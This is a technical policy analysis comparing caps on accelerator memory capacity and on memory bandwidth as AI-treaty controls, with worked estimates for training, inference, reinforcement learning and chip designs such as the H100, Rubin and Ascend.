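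Some other optimisers need less memory than Adam. DeepSeek trained most of its V4 models' weights with Muon, which keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. If everything else stayed the same, this would reduce the requirement to 12 bytes per parameter and raise the limit to about 107 billion parameters, still far fewer than the largest open models have. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, trained with a variant of Muon. At 12 bytes per parameter, that model would need 12,000 GB, the memory of 150 H100s.

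The same threshold therefore limits training much more than running. An owner with 1,280 GB can run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, but can train a model of only about 80 to 100 billion parameters by these methods if everything has to stay in accelerator memory. This probably helps explain why adding a memory test made secret training so much more expensive in MIRI's simulation. A developer who scatters a training run over small unregistered sites has to either choose a model that fits at each site or split the model between sites over slow links.

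However, the distinction between training a model and running one is becoming less sharp. SemiAnalysis notes that developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. Producing and scoring the answers is the same work as running a model, so a developer could do that part on hardware with too little memory to update the weights.

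### The argument for a capacity cap

The case for capping gigabytes can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. The most capable AI models are large.
2. A model is useful only if its weights and cache are in fast memory.
3. Therefore, the amount of fast memory someone has limits how capable a model they can run.

The first premise, that capable models are large, is true of the best open models, but the size needed for a given level of ability is falling. DeepSeek compared V4-Flash, the smaller model in its 2026 series, with its earlier V3.2, testing both before the final stages of training. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for V3.2, yet it scored higher on 17 of the 24 benchmarks. It did worse on some tests of coding and mathematics, and these are the company's own results. At Ergo's 0.57 bytes per parameter, V4-Flash would need about 160 GB, compared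 with 671 GB for V3.2 at 8 bits. Seven copies would fit under the MIRI threshold, with some memory left for serving users.

Larger models still do better, especially in knowledge of facts. On a benchmark of short factual questions, V4-Pro answered 55.2% correctly and the smaller V4-Flash 30.1%. The gap is smaller in reasoning, where DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash achieves results comparable to V4-Pro's when it can write more intermediate steps before answering. An owner with too little memory for a large model can therefore partly compensate by running a smaller one for longer. A fixed cap would still limit the size of models, but it would limit their abilities less each year, so the parties would have to keep lowering it to maintain the same effect.

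An owner can also keep a model's weights in a server's ordinary memory instead of the accelerator's fast memory. Ordinary memory is cheap, and a cap on accelerator memory would not count it. The model then runs more slowly because, as Davies and colleagues note, the chips can read those weights only as fast as the link between the server and the accelerator allows.

How much keeping weights in ordinary memory slows a model down depends on the model. Suppose someone has a single H100 and a terabyte of ordinary memory, connected by a link that carries 64 GB a second. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its weights for every token, so even with 80 GB of them on the H100, fetching the other 325 GB would take about five seconds per token. A 100-token answer would take more than eight minutes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be much faster. The weights it uses for every token would fit on the H100, and the owner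 would need to fetch only the six selected experts in each layer, about 12 to 14 GB per token. That would allow up to five tokens a second, so the same answer could take as little as 20 seconds. The H100 has one-sixteenth of the accelerator memory that the MIRI draft exempts.

This would not work well for a large service. When hundreds of people use the model at once, their tokens go to different experts, so the chips must fetch nearly all the weights for each step. The second premise is therefore much stronger for a company with many customers than for a single user willing to wait. A capacity cap could restrain mass deployment, but it would do little to stop a small group from using a very large model slowly.

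Compression also changes what fits under the threshold. Ergo takes 2.22 TB at 16 bits, which is over the threshold, but two copies of the compressed 626 GB version would fit under it. Owners can also move the caches of inactive conversations to disk, as DeepSeek does, or compress them further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that shares its cache between layers and stores most of it at 4 bits.

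Developers may also need less memory than they now use. SemiAnalysis observes that they adopt memory-saving techniques when memory is tight and relax them when chips with more memory arrive. A treaty would give them a strong reason to bring those techniques back, so a cap based on current use would probably be too high.

The argument is about running models, but the MIRI draft is mainly meant to prevent dangerous training. Memory capacity limits the size of the model that a developer can train by ordinary methods, but not how long the training lasts. Patel and Singh estimate that a training run takes six operations per parameter per training token. The memory required depends on the number of parameters and on how much text the chips process at once. It doesn't depend on the total number of tokens, because the chips discard each batch before they load the next.

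A developer with sixteen H100s could train a 70-billion-parameter model in the 1,120 GB described above. At full speed, the chips do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where the MIRI draft starts monitoring training, and two years to reach 10^24, where it prohibits training. Matching the 6.3 × 10^24 operations used to train Llama 3 70B would take more than twelve years. Real training runs are slower because chips never sustain their full speed.

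Slow arithmetic therefore makes this developer's project impractical. If the developer replaced the H100s with sixteen chips that had the same 80 GB of memory but ten times the arithmetic speed, the project would take about 15 months instead of twelve years. A treaty that capped only gigabytes would treat the two clusters as identical.

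## What a cap on terabytes per second limits

A cap on terabytes per second would also treat those two clusters as identical if the faster chips read memory no faster than H100s do. The cap could still hold the faster cluster back, because a processor can only work on numbers that have reached it from memory. The size of this effect depends on how many operations a task does with each byte the chip reads, which ranges from one or two to thousands.

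### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or bandwidth limits a task. As Patel and Singh explain, it puts a ceiling on speed:

attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip does per byte it reads from memory. In the roofline model, named for the shape of its graph, the limit on a chip's speed rises with arithmetic intensity until it reaches the chip's peak speed and then stays flat.

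An H100 has a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so the two limits meet at about 295 operations per byte (990 ÷ 3.35). A workload that does fewer operations per byte is limited by bandwidth and would run no faster on a chip with more FLOP/s, while one that does more is limited by arithmetic and would gain nothing from extra bandwidth.

Decoding for one user is at the low end. The chip does about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition, and a 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the intensity is about one operation per byte (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *RooflineBench*). An H100 can therefore do at most 3.35 trillion operations a second for a single user, about a third of 1% of its peak.

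The crossover is much lower on small devices. Bi and colleagues put it between 9 and 38 operations per byte for five machines, including a gaming graphics card and a Raspberry Pi. A data-centre chip can do far more operations for each byte it can read, so more of its computing capacity is idle when it decodes for one person.

Serving several users together raises the intensity, because the chip reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token. With 32 users, the chip does about 32 operations per byte of weights. An H100 would need about 295 users to reach the crossover if it had to read only the weights.

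However, the chip must also read each user's KV cache, and users cannot share those reads. In Llama 3.1 405B, sixteen heads use each cached number and do two operations with it, or 32 operations per byte at 8 bits. Adding users does not change this figure. The H100's arithmetic is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its crossover at 8 bits is about 590 operations per byte. Patel and Singh conclude that bandwidth limits this part of decoding however many users there are.

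| Task on an H100 at 16 bits | Operations per byte | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding for one user | 1 | Bandwidth |
| Decoding for 32 users, short conversations | About 30 | Bandwidth |
| Prefill of a 4,000-token prompt | Up to 4,000 | Arithmetic |
| Large multiplications in pre-training | About 1,500 to 4,100 | Arithmetic |

Prefill is far above the crossover. When Llama 3 70B processes the 4,000-token tenancy agreement on two H100s, the arithmetic takes at least 0.28 seconds, while reading the weights takes about 0.02 seconds. A treaty could cut the chips' bandwidth by more than half without noticeably delaying the first word of the answer, but the rest of the answer would come at less than half the speed.

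### The shortest time per token

When bandwidth is the limit, the shortest possible time per token is

time per token ≥ (weights read + cache read) ÷ bandwidth

Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, have a combined memory bandwidth of 53.6 TB/s. Running Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits for one person with a short conversation requires reading about 406 GB from memory for each token. That takes 7.6 milliseconds, so the person gets at most about 132 tokens a second.

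With the 32 long conversations from the capacity example, the chips must read all 946 GB for each step. That takes at least 17.6 milliseconds, so each user gets at most about 57 tokens a second and the whole group about 1,800. The arithmetic for the same step would take about 1.4 milliseconds at full speed. If the company switched to chips with the same memory bandwidth but a fifth of the arithmetic speed, these users would still get tokens at the same rate.

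The main difference between the two caps is that a limit on bandwidth restricts how much work the company can do in a day, while a limit on capacity does not. At 1,800 tokens a second, the sixteen H100s can generate at most about 157 million tokens a day with this model and these conversation lengths. A treaty meant to restrain the total amount of work AI systems do would therefore have a reason to cap terabytes per second.

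The number of tokens the chips can generate under a bandwidth cap still depends on the software. Storing the weights and cache at 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the bytes the chips have to read and so double the maximum speed. Shorter conversations would also raise the maximum speed, because they need a smaller cache.

The bound applies to each reading of the weights, so a model can also get around it when it produces several tokens per reading. In "speculative decoding", a small, fast program guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass, much as it processes a prompt, and keeps them up to the first mistake. If Llama 3.1 405B gained three tokens per pass on average, its ceiling would rise from 132 tokens a second to nearly 400. The extra checking uses computing capacity that would otherwise be idle, so an owner with plenty of FLOP/s can partly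 make up for scarce bandwidth.

Companies are already working hard on this. LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026) describes two forms of speculative decoding for a mixture-of-experts model on four of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, where one user was getting 288 tokens a second before the work began. It also mentions Xiaomi's June 2026 claim of 1,000 tokens a second for a trillion-parameter model.

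### Models that read only some of their weights

A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its weights in memory, but it reads only some of them for each token. A bandwidth cap therefore limits it much less than it would limit a dense model of the same size.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. At the precisions DeepSeek chose, it reads roughly 38 GB of weights per token, less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B reads. The bandwidth of sixteen H100s would limit one user of the model to about 1,400 tokens a second.

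The advantage shrinks as more users join, because their tokens go to different experts. Each token uses six of the 384 selectable experts in a layer. If the choices were random and independent, 32 tokens would together use about 40% of the experts, and 200 tokens would use 96%. With 32 users, the chips would have to read roughly 360 GB per step, so each user could get about 150 tokens a second. That is a ninth of the single-user ceiling, but more than twice Llama's speed with the same number of users.

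Newer models also do more arithmetic per byte of cache. In latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, all the heads in a layer share one compressed entry per token, so the chip does more arithmetic with each byte it reads. Bi and colleagues compared three cache designs in models of about 1.5 billion parameters, and latent attention did the most arithmetic per byte whether prompts and answers were long or short. *The New LLM Bottleneck* (2025) argues that latent attention and mixture-of-experts designs together free hardware designers from having to concentrate on speeding up one part of the model that waits for memory, and that they should aim for a balance of arithmetic, capacity, bandwidth and links between chips.

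A bandwidth cap works best when bandwidth is the scarce resource. Davies and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 does about 90 operations per byte with 32 users, compared with 42 for Llama 3.1 405B. They also calculate that with many users and short conversations, arithmetic rather than bandwidth limits DeepSeek-V3 on every chip they modelled that uses DRAM. A provider with such traffic could lose some bandwidth without losing any output.

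### NVIDIA's study of the limits

Davies and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA's research arm, built a model called LIMINAL to find out how fast decoding could get on present and future hardware. It adds one term to the bound above:

time per token = max(arithmetic time, reading time) + delays

The delays arise because a large model is spread over many chips. Each chip multiplies its own share of the weights, then the chips must combine their partial results before any can start the next step. This exchange takes time even when the chips have little data to send. For dense models such as Llama, the study assumes three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds on systems of more than sixteen chips.

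The baseline is a hypothetical chip similar to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, with 96 GB of memory, 4 TB/s of bandwidth and 2,250 trillion FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. The researchers also modelled chips with faster types of memory and systems of up to 128 chips.

When Llama 3.1 405B runs on 128 baseline chips, reading the weights at a combined 512 TB/s takes about 0.8 milliseconds per token. The 378 exchanges per token, three for each of the model's 126 layers, add almost 0.6 milliseconds of delay. If every chip had eight times the bandwidth, the reading time would fall to 0.1 milliseconds but the delay would stay the same. The total would fall from about 1.4 milliseconds to 0.7, so the model would run only twice as fast.

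Davies and colleagues find that doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth of HBM3 gives each user much faster answers, but that further increases add less and less speed. To benefit from very fast memory, a system of 64 to 128 chips would have to complete each exchange between them in less than a microsecond.

Sankaralingam, one of the study's researchers, gives another set of speeds in a talk, *Serving Intelligence*. The table shows five of the models he covers, including Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The second system has sixteen times as many chips as the first, and so sixteen times the bandwidth.

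| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens/s for one user, 8 chips | Tokens/s for one user, 128 chips | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 402 billion | 80 | 780 | 9.8× |
| Llama 3 70B | 68 billion | 381 | 2,100 | 5.5× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 billion | 522 | 2,400 | 4.6× |
| Qwen3-235B | 21 billion | 863 | 1,900 | 2.2× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 billion | 3,200 | 5,000 | 1.6× |

Extra bandwidth helps least with models that read little data per token, because delays already take up much of their running time. A cap on total bandwidth would therefore restrict a user of Llama 3 405B much more than a user of GPT-OSS-120B, at least when each has a large system to themselves.

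The DeepSeek-V3 row also shows why the talk's figures are better. The study's figure for that model was 52 tokens a second on eight chips, which is about the number of times those chips could read all its weights in a second. The speed in the table is ten times higher, which is consistent with a model that reads only the weights it uses for each token.

When a provider fills the memory of 128 chips with as many conversations as it can hold, each user gets 42 tokens a second with any of the eight models for which Sankaralingam gives speeds. The chips have to read nearly their whole memory for each step, and at 4 TB/s a chip can read 96 GB about 42 times a second. For a busy service, the speed of each user's answer therefore depends on the ratio of bandwidth to capacity, and the model makes little difference.

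LIMINAL is a set of equations that leaves out software overheads and assumes that chips fetch data from memory almost perfectly, so the speeds it gives are upper limits. But measurements on real systems also suggest that chips with similar memory can differ a lot in output. SemiAnalysis compared two systems built from Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model. The system with fast links joining up to 72 chips processed about three times as many tokens per chip as the ordinary servers, at a similar speed for each user. The two systems also used different software, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

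### How close real chips come to the bound

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) compared the bandwidth bound with measured speeds for a single user. Chen ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 16-bit weights, on four NVIDIA chips, using conversations of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory, which left 44 results. Each result is the median of 30 decoding steps after five warm-up steps.

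Chen then divided the theoretical minimum time for each combination by the time he measured. A score of 100% would mean the chip read memory at its full rated speed throughout.

| Chip | Rated bandwidth | Score, Qwen-2.5-7B with 2,048 tokens | Median score, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 81% | 69% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 72% | 52% |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 31% | 28% |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 27% | 26% |

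The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast. Chen attributes this to the server's main processor, which has to start each of the many small calculations that make up a token and takes about the same time to start them on any accelerator. A slow chip is still reading from memory when the next instruction arrives, but a fast chip has already finished and has to wait.

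He tested this by recording the whole sequence of calculations once and having the chip replay it, which removes most of the waiting. Over ten sessions, this made the H100 about 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. The result only partly supports the explanation, because the replay closed less than a third of the H100's gap from the theoretical minimum. The H100 still took 11.8 milliseconds per token, more than twice that minimum. Every chip also scored lowest on the longest conversations it completed, which a fixed delay for starting calculations would not explain. The software may have read the cache inefficiently.

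These results probably understate what a large AI company can achieve. Chen used general-purpose software for most of the tests, but he notes that the software that companies use to serve many customers already includes the replay technique. He also tested small models, which have less to read from memory between one instruction and the next. A treaty would mostly concern much larger models, for which reading takes up more of the time.

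Still, rated bandwidth is a poor guide to actual speed unless the software is good. Chen also compressed one model to 4 bits on the L4, which should have made it nearly four times as fast. One widely used method cut the time per token from 62.3 milliseconds to 59.4, another to 45.2, and a third to 17.4. With the best method, the L4 reached about two-thirds of the speed of an H100 running the uncompressed model, with an eleventh of the bandwidth. An H100 running a compressed model would have been faster still, but an owner restricted to slow memory would have a strong incentive to find good software.

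A cap on bandwidth per chip would also have different effects from a cap on total bandwidth. Under a per-chip cap, an owner could still get faster answers by spreading the model across more chips, but this would cost more, and delays between chips would eventually limit the speed. A provider that only wanted more total output could run more copies of the model in parallel, and only a cap on total bandwidth would stop that.

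### Pre-training

Most of the evidence so far concerns running finished models. IAPS assumes that bandwidth is also a good proxy for the ability to train models, but whether it is depends on the training work. That work starts with pre-training, a long stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Most of the arithmetic in pre-training consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a chip processes *m* tokens with a block of weights that is *k* numbers by *n*. It does 2 × *m* × *k* × *n* operations. It has to read the tokens' current values (*m* × *k* numbers) and the weights (*k* × *n*), and write the results (*m* × *n*). At two bytes per number, this gives

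operations per byte = 1 ÷ (1/*m* + 1/*k* + 1/*n*)

In the formula, intensity is high only if all three dimensions are large. In decoding for one user, *m* is 1, so intensity is close to 1 however large the weights are. In pre-training, *m* can be in the thousands.

A typical block of weights in Llama 3.1 405B is 16,384 by 16,384 numbers. A chip processing 8,192 tokens at a time with such a block does 4,096 operations per byte. Developers usually divide each block among several chips, which lowers the figure. With an eight-way split, each chip has a strip 2,048 numbers wide and does about 1,490 operations per byte, still five times the H100's crossover. Bandwidth would limit the chip only if it fell below about 0.66 TB/s, a fifth of the H100's actual bandwidth. The real margin is smaller, because a chip can't hold all these numbers beside its arithmetic units and has to read some more than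 once.

Other steps in training do very little arithmetic per byte. Between the multiplications, the chip rescales and adds up intermediate results, and bandwidth limits how fast it can do so. At the end of each round, the optimiser updates every weight. With the Adam method described earlier, it reads and writes about 28 bytes per parameter. For a 70-billion-parameter model on sixteen H100s, the update takes about 0.04 seconds. If the developer processes a million tokens between updates, the multiplications take at least 26 seconds, so the optimiser adds very little to the training time.

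The effect of a cap on the whole run depends on the share of time that the chip spends waiting for memory. If that share is *s* and the cap divides bandwidth by *r*, the new running time is

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *r*

times the old one, assuming the rest of the work doesn't slow down. If memory accounts for 10% of the time in pre-training, halving the bandwidth makes the run 10% longer. Halving the arithmetic speed would make it 90% longer.

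Bandwidth matters more for chips with much faster arithmetic. The hypothetical chips with ten times the arithmetic speed of an H100 would need about 2,950 operations per byte to reach their rated speed if their memory were no faster. At 1,490 operations per byte, they would reach only about half of it. A bandwidth cap would therefore limit pre-training too, but only on chips much faster than an H100, and developers could raise the speed at which the limit takes effect by dividing the blocks among fewer chips.

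### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model generates practice answers, which is decoding, and developers then adjust its weights to favour the good ones, which resembles pre-training. The two steps therefore have different bottlenecks.

Longer answers require more decoding. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) argue that reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, need much more memory bandwidth because their outputs are long and their arithmetic intensity is low. These models also write long answers during reinforcement learning.

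Suppose a developer trains Llama 3.1 405B on 160 H100s, which have enough memory for the weights, gradients and optimiser. The developer then generates answers with ten copies of the model at 8 bits, each on sixteen chips. Each copy writes 32 answers at once, each 65,536 tokens long. The caches are half full on average, so each copy reads 675 GB to add one token to each of its answers, which takes at least 12.6 milliseconds. At that speed, the answers are ready after about 14 minutes.

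The developer now has about 21 million tokens to train on. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, plus about a third more to compare each token with earlier ones in such long answers. If the chips run at half their full arithmetic speed, training takes about 14 minutes, as long as decoding, so each round lasts 28 minutes. Halving either the bandwidth or the arithmetic speed would lengthen the round to 42 minutes.

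In practice, decoding could take a larger or smaller share of the time. Chen's measurements show that decoding runs slower than the bandwidth bound allows. Answers also differ in length, so once most are finished, each read of the weights serves only the few that remain. Both effects increase decoding's share. But the developer could start the answers at different times and fit about 100 into each copy's memory at once, which would cut the decoding time to around 8 minutes. A model with a smaller cache would cut it further, as would speculative decoding.

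Reinforcement learning is also easier than pre-training to spread over many slow chips, because separate copies of the model can generate answers without exchanging data at every step. A per-chip bandwidth cap would make the developer buy more chips for this part of the work. A cap on total bandwidth across all chips would make it harder to compensate by adding chips.

Suppose a treaty limited every chip to 1,400 GB/s, the level at which the bills in Congress would require a licence, and the developer replaced the 160 H100s with chips that had the same arithmetic speed and memory capacity. Generating the answers would take about 33 minutes instead of 14, and a full round of reinforcement learning would take 47 minutes instead of 28. The large multiplications in pre-training would run as fast as before, because they perform 1,490 operations per byte, so the chips would still get numbers from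 memory faster than they could use them. A developer could therefore pre-train a frontier model under this cap with little delay, and the cap would mainly slow later work in which the model generates text.

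## Hardware where the two quantities come apart

A chip with the H100's 80 GB of memory but only 1,400 GB/s of bandwidth would need 57 milliseconds to read everything it holds. An H100 needs 24. This is the chip's full-memory read time:

full-memory read time = capacity ÷ bandwidth

A long read time means a lot of memory for the bandwidth, and a short one means the reverse.

### Why the read time matters

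An H100 with a full memory has to read nearly everything it holds to give each user one more token, which limits each user to 42 tokens a second. When the memory holds fewer conversations, there is less to read and every user gets tokens faster. Memory traffic alone therefore can't lower a user's maximum speed below 42 tokens a second.

Buying more chips doesn't change this, because all the chips read their own memory at the same time. Davies and colleagues' baseline chips also have a read time of 24 milliseconds. With memory full, they estimate that each user of Llama 3 70B gets 42 or 43 tokens a second, whether the system has 8, 32 or 128 of these chips. Users get fewer tokens a second if arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The estimate falls to 17 for DeepSeek-V3 with as many short conversations as 128 chips can hold.

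Adding another stack of the same kind also leaves the read time unchanged, while making the stacks taller lengthens it. According to SemiAnalysis, a newer generation of HBM brings both faster connections and denser layers. These need not improve at the same rate, so the read time can lengthen or shorten. Capacity and bandwidth rise in proportion only when chips use more of the same stacks.

According to AMD, its MI325X has 256 GB of memory, 6 TB/s of bandwidth and 8,192 data lines, enough for eight stacks. Each stack therefore holds 32 GB, twice as much as an H100 stack, but delivers only about 12% more bandwidth. The MI325X takes 43 milliseconds to read all of its memory.

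Chips with the same generation of HBM can also differ in their ratio of capacity to bandwidth. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* compares AMD's newer MI455X, with 432 GB and 23.3 TB/s, with NVIDIA's Rubin, with 288 GB and 19.2 TB/s. Both use HBM4, but AMD's chip has 50% more capacity and only 21% more bandwidth. Rubin's ratio changed in September 2026, when NVIDIA lowered its rated bandwidth from 22 TB/s without changing its capacity, as TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reported.

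### Comparing ten designs

The table below lists ten designs in order of read time. Most figures are the manufacturers' ratings. The H20 figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the Ascend figures come from Huawei's September 2025 roadmap. The first chip is a hypothetical design from Davies and colleagues. The last two columns divide memory by arithmetic speed in H100-equivalents, using the precision at which each chip has its highest TPP.

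| Hardware and year | GB | TB/s | Full-memory read time | GB per H100-equivalent | TB/s per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with on-chip memory only (modelled, 2025) | 0.5 | 117 | 0.004 ms | 0.9 | 205 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 288 | 19.2 | 15 ms | 33 | 2.2 |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 80 | 3.35 | 24 ms | 80 | 3.35 |
| NVIDIA H20 (2024) | 96 | 4.0 | 24 ms | 642 | 27 |
| Google Ironwood TPU (2025) | 192 | 7.4 | 26 ms | 82 | 3.2 |
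| NVIDIA H200 (2023) | 141 | 4.8 | 29 ms | 141 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (planned for 2026) | 144 | 4.0 | 36 ms | 285 | 7.9 |
| AMD MI325X (2024) | 256 | 6.0 | 43 ms | 194 | 4.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (planned for 2026) | 128 | 1.6 | 80 ms | 253 | 3.2 |
| NVIDIA Vera, a general-purpose processor (2026) | 1,500 | 1.2 | 1,250 ms | – | – |

The seven HBM accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD and Google, including the MI455X, have read times between 15 and 43 milliseconds. A treaty covering only such chips could cap either quantity with broadly similar results. The differences are much larger for the other designs and in the columns that account for arithmetic speed.

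Rubin has the least memory for its arithmetic speed of any HBM chip in the table, mainly because it is so fast at low precision. NVIDIA rates it at about four times the speed of an H100 at 16 bits, which would give it 71 GB and 4.8 TB/s per H100-equivalent. At 8 bits, it is nearly nine times as fast as an H100. An owner could therefore keep only one Rubin chip unregistered under the MIRI draft, even though two would have less than half the permitted memory.

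### The H100 and the H200

The H200 has the same arithmetic ratings as the H100 but 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. NVIDIA claims that one H200 runs Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast as one H100. A treaty that counted only H100-equivalents would count the two chips equally.

In NVIDIA's comparison, each user sends a prompt of about 2,000 tokens and receives 128 tokens. The H100 serves 8 users at a time and the H200 serves 32. Each weight must take up 8 bits or less, because 16-bit weights would not fit on the H100 and would leave only about 1 GB for caches on the H200. At 8 bits, the weights leave 10 GB free on the H100 and 71 GB on the H200.

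A rough calculation can separate the effects of the two improvements. It assumes 8-bit weights, a 16-bit cache and chips that always reach their rated speeds. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, so it takes about 0.14 seconds per user on both chips. Decoding for eight users takes the H100 about 2.9 seconds, or 0.36 seconds per user, which brings its total to 0.51 seconds per user.

| Change to the H100 | Users at a time | Chip time per user | Gain in output |
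|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.51 s | – |
| H200's bandwidth only | 8 | 0.40 s | 1.3× |
| H200's capacity only | 32 | 0.25 s | 2.0× |
| Both | 32 | 0.22 s | 2.3× |

Capacity contributes more than bandwidth here because it lets four times as many users share each reading of the weights. If capacity had grown without bandwidth, each user would get about 36 tokens a second, down from 44, because the chip would have more caches to read. The extra bandwidth more than makes up for this. NVIDIA's figure of 1.9 is lower than the calculated 2.3, as expected, since chips don't always reach their rated speeds.

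The result depends on the workload and the numbers of users NVIDIA chose. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* finds the improvements most useful for long conversations and large caches, where the H100 runs out of memory first.

### Chips built for one kind of work

The H20, which NVIDIA designed to stay within US limits on arithmetic speed, has 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed but slightly more memory and bandwidth. It is much slower than an H100 at prefill but could be up to 19% faster when decoding for a single user. Under MIRI's original definition, which counted only arithmetic, an owner could have run 107 H20s, with eight times the total memory bandwidth of sixteen H100s, without registering them. The 1,280 GB memory threshold reduces the number of H20s an owner can run unregistered to 13.

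Huawei's two Ascend chips show the difference between capacity and bandwidth even more clearly, because they use the same processor with different memory. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decoding and training. Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic, so Huawei can use slower, cheaper memory in the 950PR. The 950DT has only an eighth more capacity but two and a half times the bandwidth. A cap on capacity would barely distinguish the two chips, while a bandwidth cap of 2 TB/s would allow the 950PR and ban the 950DT.

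Some companies, including Groq and Cerebras, build accelerators that keep the model in SRAM, which is memory on the processor itself. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space. The modelled SRAM chip has 35 times the bandwidth of an H100 and less than 1% of its capacity. It would take about 790 of these chips just to hold the weights of Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits.

If a treaty capped only memory capacity, at 1,280 GB, an owner could have 2,500 of these chips. Their combined bandwidth would be more than 5,000 times that of sixteen H100s, though delays between chips would waste most of it. Cost is a more serious obstacle. Davies and colleagues estimate that SRAM-based designs are nearly ten times less cost-effective than the alternatives when users don't need very fast answers. But combining the two kinds of memory may be more practical than using SRAM alone. NVIDIA now offers racks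 of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin, and projects large gains for models with a trillion parameters.

Vera, the general-purpose processor that NVIDIA pairs with Rubin, is at the other extreme. It has up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X, a type of memory also common in phones and laptops. That is more memory than eighteen H100s have, but Vera has only about a third of the bandwidth of one H100. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fit easily. Generating a token requires reading only about 38 GB of the model's weights, so a single user could get up to 30 tokens a second, faster than most people read. If the memory were full and all of its contents were in use, the rate would fall below one token a second.

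Any memory cap would have to specify which kinds of memory count. Counting SRAM would bring the small, fast caches on every processor under the cap, and leaving out LPDDR5X would exempt Vera.

### Two states, one cap

Suppose two states agree to limit the memory of each accelerator they make and to operate the same number of accelerators, so that neither can make up for the limit by running more of them. Firms in the leading state can build chips as good as Rubin, while firms in the trailing state can build the Ascend 950DT. Each state then designs its next chip to get the most out of whatever the treaty doesn't limit.

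The limits, when they apply, are those of the H100: 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s.

| Limit on each accelerator | Leading state's chip | Trailing state's chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 288 GB, 19.2 TB/s | 144 GB, 4 TB/s |
| 80 GB | 80 GB, 19.2 TB/s | 80 GB, 4 TB/s |
| 3.35 TB/s | 3,000 GB, 2.4 TB/s | 3,000 GB, 2.4 TB/s |
| 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s |

**A cap on gigabytes.** Rubin has 288 GB of memory, in eight stacks of 36 GB. To meet the cap, the leading state's designers could shrink every stack to 10 GB and keep all 19.2 TB/s, because a stack's bandwidth doesn't depend on its number of layers. Sixteen of these 80 GB chips could run Llama 3.1 405B for the 32 long conversations in the earlier example at up to 325 tokens a second per user, not counting delays between chips. Sixteen H100s, with the same amount of memory, reach 57.

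The trailing state can do the same with its own stacks, but it has only 4 TB/s to preserve, so its users would get at most 68 tokens a second. The cap removes the leading state's advantage in capacity but not its larger advantage in bandwidth. The leading state could get far more bandwidth if it were willing to pay for SRAM. Davies and colleagues also modelled a wafer-sized accelerator with 11 GB and 2,250 TB/s, which is one-seventh of the permitted memory and about 670 times the H100's bandwidth.

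If a treaty capped gigabytes, a company might still pay for eight HBM stacks and leave them mostly empty, because the cap would restrict only what the stacks hold. Designers do tend to use fewer stacks when HBM is scarce, which normally reduces bandwidth as well, but that is because a shortage makes the whole stack expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes tests of that chip with 192 or 256 GB instead of the 1 TB that NVIDIA had announced, some of them with fewer stacks, because of concerns about supply. The H20 is a closer precedent, since its limit was a legal one, and NVIDIA cut only the quantity that the law restricted.

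**A cap on terabytes per second.** Under this cap, designers have a strong reason to add more memory but no reason to use bandwidth above 3.35 TB/s. Two sets of Vera's memory would provide 3 TB at 2.4 TB/s. Ordinary memory is also much easier to make than HBM, whose manufacturers must thin, stack and wire layers with very little room for error. The trailing state could probably match this design, or come close.

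One such accelerator could hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits, which would otherwise take the memory of eighteen H100s. Apart from the activations, it could also hold everything needed to train a model of about 190 billion parameters with Adam. A small site with a few of these chips could therefore work on models that a cap on memory capacity would prevent it from working on, although the work might be slow.

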